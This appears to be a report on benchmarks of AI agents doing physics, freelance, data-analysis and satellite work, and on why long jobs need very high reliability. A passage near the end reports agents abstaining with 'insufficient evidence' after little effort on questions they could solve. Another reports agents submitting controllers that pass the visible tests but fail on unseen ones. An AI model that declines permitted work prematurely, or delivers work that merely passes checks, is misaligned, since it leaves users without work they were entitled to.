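The field studies come closest to measuring useful work, but they are the hardest to interpret. The participants were volunteers, and scientists tend to give a model the problems they think it can solve. Without a comparison group, a record of successful conversations also can't show that the model sped up the project. If researchers applied all four methods to the same models, they could check whether the cheap tests predict the results of the expensive ones.

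### Calculations from physicists' own research

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished problems from current research. Each of the 50 problems has a definite answer that is hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty much longer. In one, an agent has to find a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime, adapt the equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically.

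The team kept problems that models could already solve, so the set should be more representative than an exam filtered for difficulty. Five agents each attempted every problem once, with web search and software tools.

| Agent's model | Problems solved (of 50) | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
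| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Running Astra cost less than $3 per problem on average. Because it was tested on only 50 problems, its true success rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to nearly 100%.

Several more of Astra's answers had seemed wrong at first. When the physicists checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions agreed with Astra's. Nobody else took the test, so these errors are the closest thing to a human score. They suggest that specialists were less accurate than the best agent on problems they had chosen themselves.

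This is good evidence that Astra can do a well-defined research calculation, which is useful work in itself. But a physicist reaches such a calculation late in a project, after choosing a theory and a question worth asking. Chandra and colleagues' impression is that current agents are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard, and that agents asked for new problems concentrate on details that physicists find dull. The team did not measure either tendency, but it also notes that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although they had solved major problems in mathematics.

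Every other agent also failed the one problem that Astra missed. The task is to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. The wording is slightly loose, but the team kept the problem because researchers also have to infer the physics from imprecise data. It was less well defined than most of the others, though a single problem can't show that agents are weak at such problems.

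### Projects that clients paid for

Freelance work is a more direct criterion. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of which freelancers had completed for clients. Each has a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if at least two of them think that a reasonable client would accept its work and that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's.

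In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupt, empty or unusable files, which had little to do with professional skill. Around 46% of the submissions were of poor quality.

The projects cover only a small part of engineering. They include computer-aided design (CAD), product design, building and landscape architecture, and interior design. The final set has no projects from the freelance platform's categories for civil, mechanical, electrical or chemical engineering, or for physical sciences. One of the projects closest to engineering is to redesign a bathroom and produce a furniture layout for an apartment, with dimensioned plans for the lighting, electrical outlets and toilet.

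The team also excluded projects that require teamwork or client discussions, both common in engineering. But they left out several kinds of writing too, because agents could already do much of it. The index therefore doesn't measure the share of all freelance work that agents can do.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from mid-2026, reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The increase from 2.5% measures progress in the whole system, because the set-up had changed as well as the model. In 2025, the average submission cost $2.34 to generate, and some agents had a default limit of one hour. In the update, agents had up to 24 hours, a budget of at least $50 per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts.

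For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model behind it was malformed. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and an automated judge may not open it. The Center for AI Safety tuned such a judge to match the overall success rate that people gave four earlier AI models, then tried it on two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so a firm could use it to choose between them, but not to decide whether to rely on one.

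Human evaluators have limits too. Mazeika and colleagues asked them to spend at most 20 minutes on each comparison. That is probably enough time to reject a crude floor plan, but it wouldn't be enough to check whether a beam can carry its load. If the index included structural engineering, a client's acceptance would be a poor measure of success.

### The same models on an exam and at work

By November 2026, the best result on the index had risen to 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists this figure beside scores on other benchmarks, so the same models can be compared across benchmarks, which is rarely possible. Terminal-Bench-Science, in the table below, tests agents on scientific research workflows.

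| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (%) | Terminal-Bench-Science (%) | Remote Labor Index (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2 | 74.6 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7 | 58.7 | 21.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6 | 52.6 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2 | 68.1 | 20.8 |

The models rank in nearly the same order on the exam as on the paid work, with a rank correlation of 0.8. But with only four models, two random orderings would agree at least this well one time in six.

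The exam is much less informative about the size of the differences. Fable 5.2 scored 6.5 points above Opus 5.5 on the exam but completed almost twice as many projects. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 8.4 points on the exam but trailed it by 2.9 points on the projects, a gap small enough to be chance. Astra had the lowest exam score of the four models, yet it solved 49 of the 50 physics problems.

None of this tests the criterion validity of a discipline suite. Humanity's Last Exam covers many academic subjects, and the index consists largely of design, video and audio work. A chemistry suite might predict success in a chemistry laboratory better than this exam predicts success in freelance work.

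### Description is easier than explanation

Useful work in a single field requires several abilities, and a model may have only some of them. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents SDABench, which divides scientific data analysis into six kinds. Suppose a botanist has measured soil moisture and the rate at which leaves lose water. Computing the average loss is descriptive analysis, testing whether the two are related in the wider population is inferential, and working out how dry soil causes the leaves to close their pores is mechanistic.

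The main results come from simulated datasets in biology, chemistry, environmental science, geography and physics. The team wrote the equations behind each dataset, so a program can compute the right answers. Each question has an open version and a multiple-choice version with four options. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, which had the highest overall score on the open questions among the 13 general models reported.

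| Kind of analysis | What the model has to do | Open answers (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Summarise the measurements | 94.8 | 93.5 |
| Inferential | Test a claim about a wider population | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| Exploratory | Find patterns worth testing | 53.8 | 45.5 |
| Causal | Estimate the effect of an intervention | 52.8 | 40.8 |
| Mechanistic | Explain the process behind an outcome | 47.0 | 83.0 |
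| Predictive | Estimate unseen or future values | 34.5 | 58.3 |

The mechanistic score depends heavily on the question format. GPT-5.4 scored 83% on multiple choice, or 77% after correction for guessing, but only 47% on open questions. It could often recognise the right mechanism without being able to construct it, and scientists who ask for an explanation don't usually supply four possible answers.

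Accuracy depended much more on the kind of analysis than on the discipline. Averaged over the models, accuracy on open questions ranged from 39% in biology to 47% in environmental science across the five fields. Across kinds of analysis, it ranged from 29% on predictive questions to 76% on descriptive ones. The simulated fields may be more alike than real ones, because one procedure generated all of them. Still, a laboratory might learn more from a score for the kind of analysis it needs than from a score for its discipline.

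Shi and colleagues also looked for the first mistake in each wrong answer. Weak models often chose the wrong variables. Stronger models usually chose the right ones but applied an unsuitable method or misjudged how the variables were related. These mistakes are harder to notice in a finished report because the analysis starts with the right variables.

A high score on this benchmark doesn't necessarily indicate general skill at data analysis. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 5% on the open questions. After training on other questions from the same generator, it scored 53%, close to GPT-5.4's 58%. It had probably learned the benchmark's types of question, and is unlikely to analyse an unfamiliar experiment almost as well as GPT-5.4. The paper reports no results for human scientists, and all the models are older than those in the freelance comparison above.

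*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) makes a related claim about predicting advances in research. In its tests, people given the same evidence as GPT-4o correctly answered 73% of yes/no questions about 100 AI-related advances, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

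### Being right every time

An average score doesn't show whether a model would succeed again on the same task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a bad sign for work with drawings.

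*EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability on a more professional task. An agent receives raw satellite data covering up to four decades and answers questions about changes in forests, lakes, cities and other land. Each model attempted every question three times. The table gives results for five of the twelve models on 226 questions. The last column, calculated from the other columns, includes questions that a model declined to answer.

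| Model | Right on a single attempt (%) | Right on all three (%) | Right once or twice (questions) | Never right (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8 | 85.4 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0 | 77.0 | 18 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8 | 72.6 | 36 | 26 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7 | 68.1 | 49 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.1 | 41.2 | 83 | 50 |

Astra, Gemini and DeepSeek score almost the same on a single attempt, but Astra leads DeepSeek by nine points when all three attempts must be right, a difference that a conventional leaderboard would not show.

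Consistency can also be misleading. If Opus 5.5's errors fell at random, it would get all three attempts right on only 70% of questions (0.888³). It actually does so on 85.4%, because its errors tend to recur on the same questions. An analyst who ran Opus three times would see different answers on most of the 13 questions where its success varied, but might see no differences on the 20 it never got right.

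Zhang and colleagues then altered the data from only one satellite, in most cases by scaling its values by up to 20%. A careful analyst could have found the fault by comparing satellites. Of the answers that had been right on all three attempts, 53.5% became wrong in the way the altered data would suggest. Real sensors drift, so a model that can process clean measurements may still report that a forest has changed when it hasn't.

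Models are similarly unreliable in software engineering. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), seven models attempted tasks in unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task. Of the 699 combinations of model and task, 26 earned full credit on every run and 14 earned no credit on any run. The models therefore nearly always earned some credit on at least one run, but they rarely solved a task completely every time.

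### Why long jobs need very high success rates

In many engineering jobs, later steps use the results of earlier ones. An engineer designing a pumping station might read the survey, calculate the flow, choose the pump, size the pipes and check the result against a code. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes, then a job with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. For the whole job to succeed with probability q, each step must succeed with probability q^(1/n).

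| Steps | Jobs completed correctly if each step succeeds 97% of the time | Success rate per step needed for 95% of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 54% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 22% | 99.9% |

A model that scores 97% on separate questions would therefore fail almost half of the 20-step jobs. To fail only 5% of them, it would have to cut its error rate per step from 3% to about 0.3%. On a 200-question test, it would make about six mistakes at the higher rate and, on average, less than one at the lower rate, so an ordinary benchmark can barely distinguish an adequate model from an inadequate one.

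If tests or a reviewer catch 80% of a model's mistakes and the model corrects them, the effective error rate falls from 3% to 0.6% per step, and the share of 20-step jobs completed correctly rises from 54% to 89%. A firm may therefore gain more from better checks than from a slightly better model.

The calculation is too pessimistic if errors cluster in a few difficult jobs, as they seem to on the satellite questions, and too optimistic if the success rate falls as a job gets longer. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a benchmark of simulated scientific discovery, one model had to identify items by testing them in groups. It succeeded 96% of the time in shorter campaigns but only 6% in longer ones. The individual stages were no harder, but the earlier records no longer fitted in the model's working memory. Better record-keeping in the harness might prevent much of this decline.

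The time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of how many dependent steps it has. On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success didn't fall on tasks that took people longer. An agent may do in minutes the drawing that takes a person many hours in a long illustration project, but it can be unable to do a short job such as transcribing music.

### Two ways to misread a score

A score of 98% on a set of expert problems doesn't establish that a model can work unsupervised. Someone else chose the problems and wrote down everything needed to solve them, as in the discovery level of HiSciBench. The model didn't have to question its data, and the score doesn't show what happens to the 2% it got wrong. ControlHarbor's agents often submitted controllers that had passed every visible test and then failed under conditions the agents hadn't seen.

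A low score does not prove that a model lacks ability, partly because the answer key may contain errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), reviewers examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with wrong or unphysical reference answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-graded leading physics benchmarks found broken evaluations and models scoring close to the maximum.

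A model can also lose points by being cautious. On the satellite questions that required mapping a change from images to recognise it, Astra and two related models answered "insufficient evidence" in 46% to 67% of runs, usually after very little work. When they did answer, they were right 85% to 98% of the time. They may have chosen the easier questions, but Opus 5.5 consistently solved almost half of the questions that Astra always declined. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to early abstention rather than wrong maps. Instructing the models to attempt the map first might raise their scores considerably.

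Which mistake is worse depends on how easily someone can check the work. If a simulation can thoroughly test a proposed controller in minutes, trying a model with a mediocre score takes little effort, and rejecting it could mean losing a useful tool. Trusting a high exam score is much more dangerous when the model is designing a foundation, where a flaw might appear only years after construction. Low scores also go out of date quickly. A design firm that ruled out agents because of the 2.5% result in October 2025 would, about a year later, have been relying on a figure that was too low by a factor of 16.
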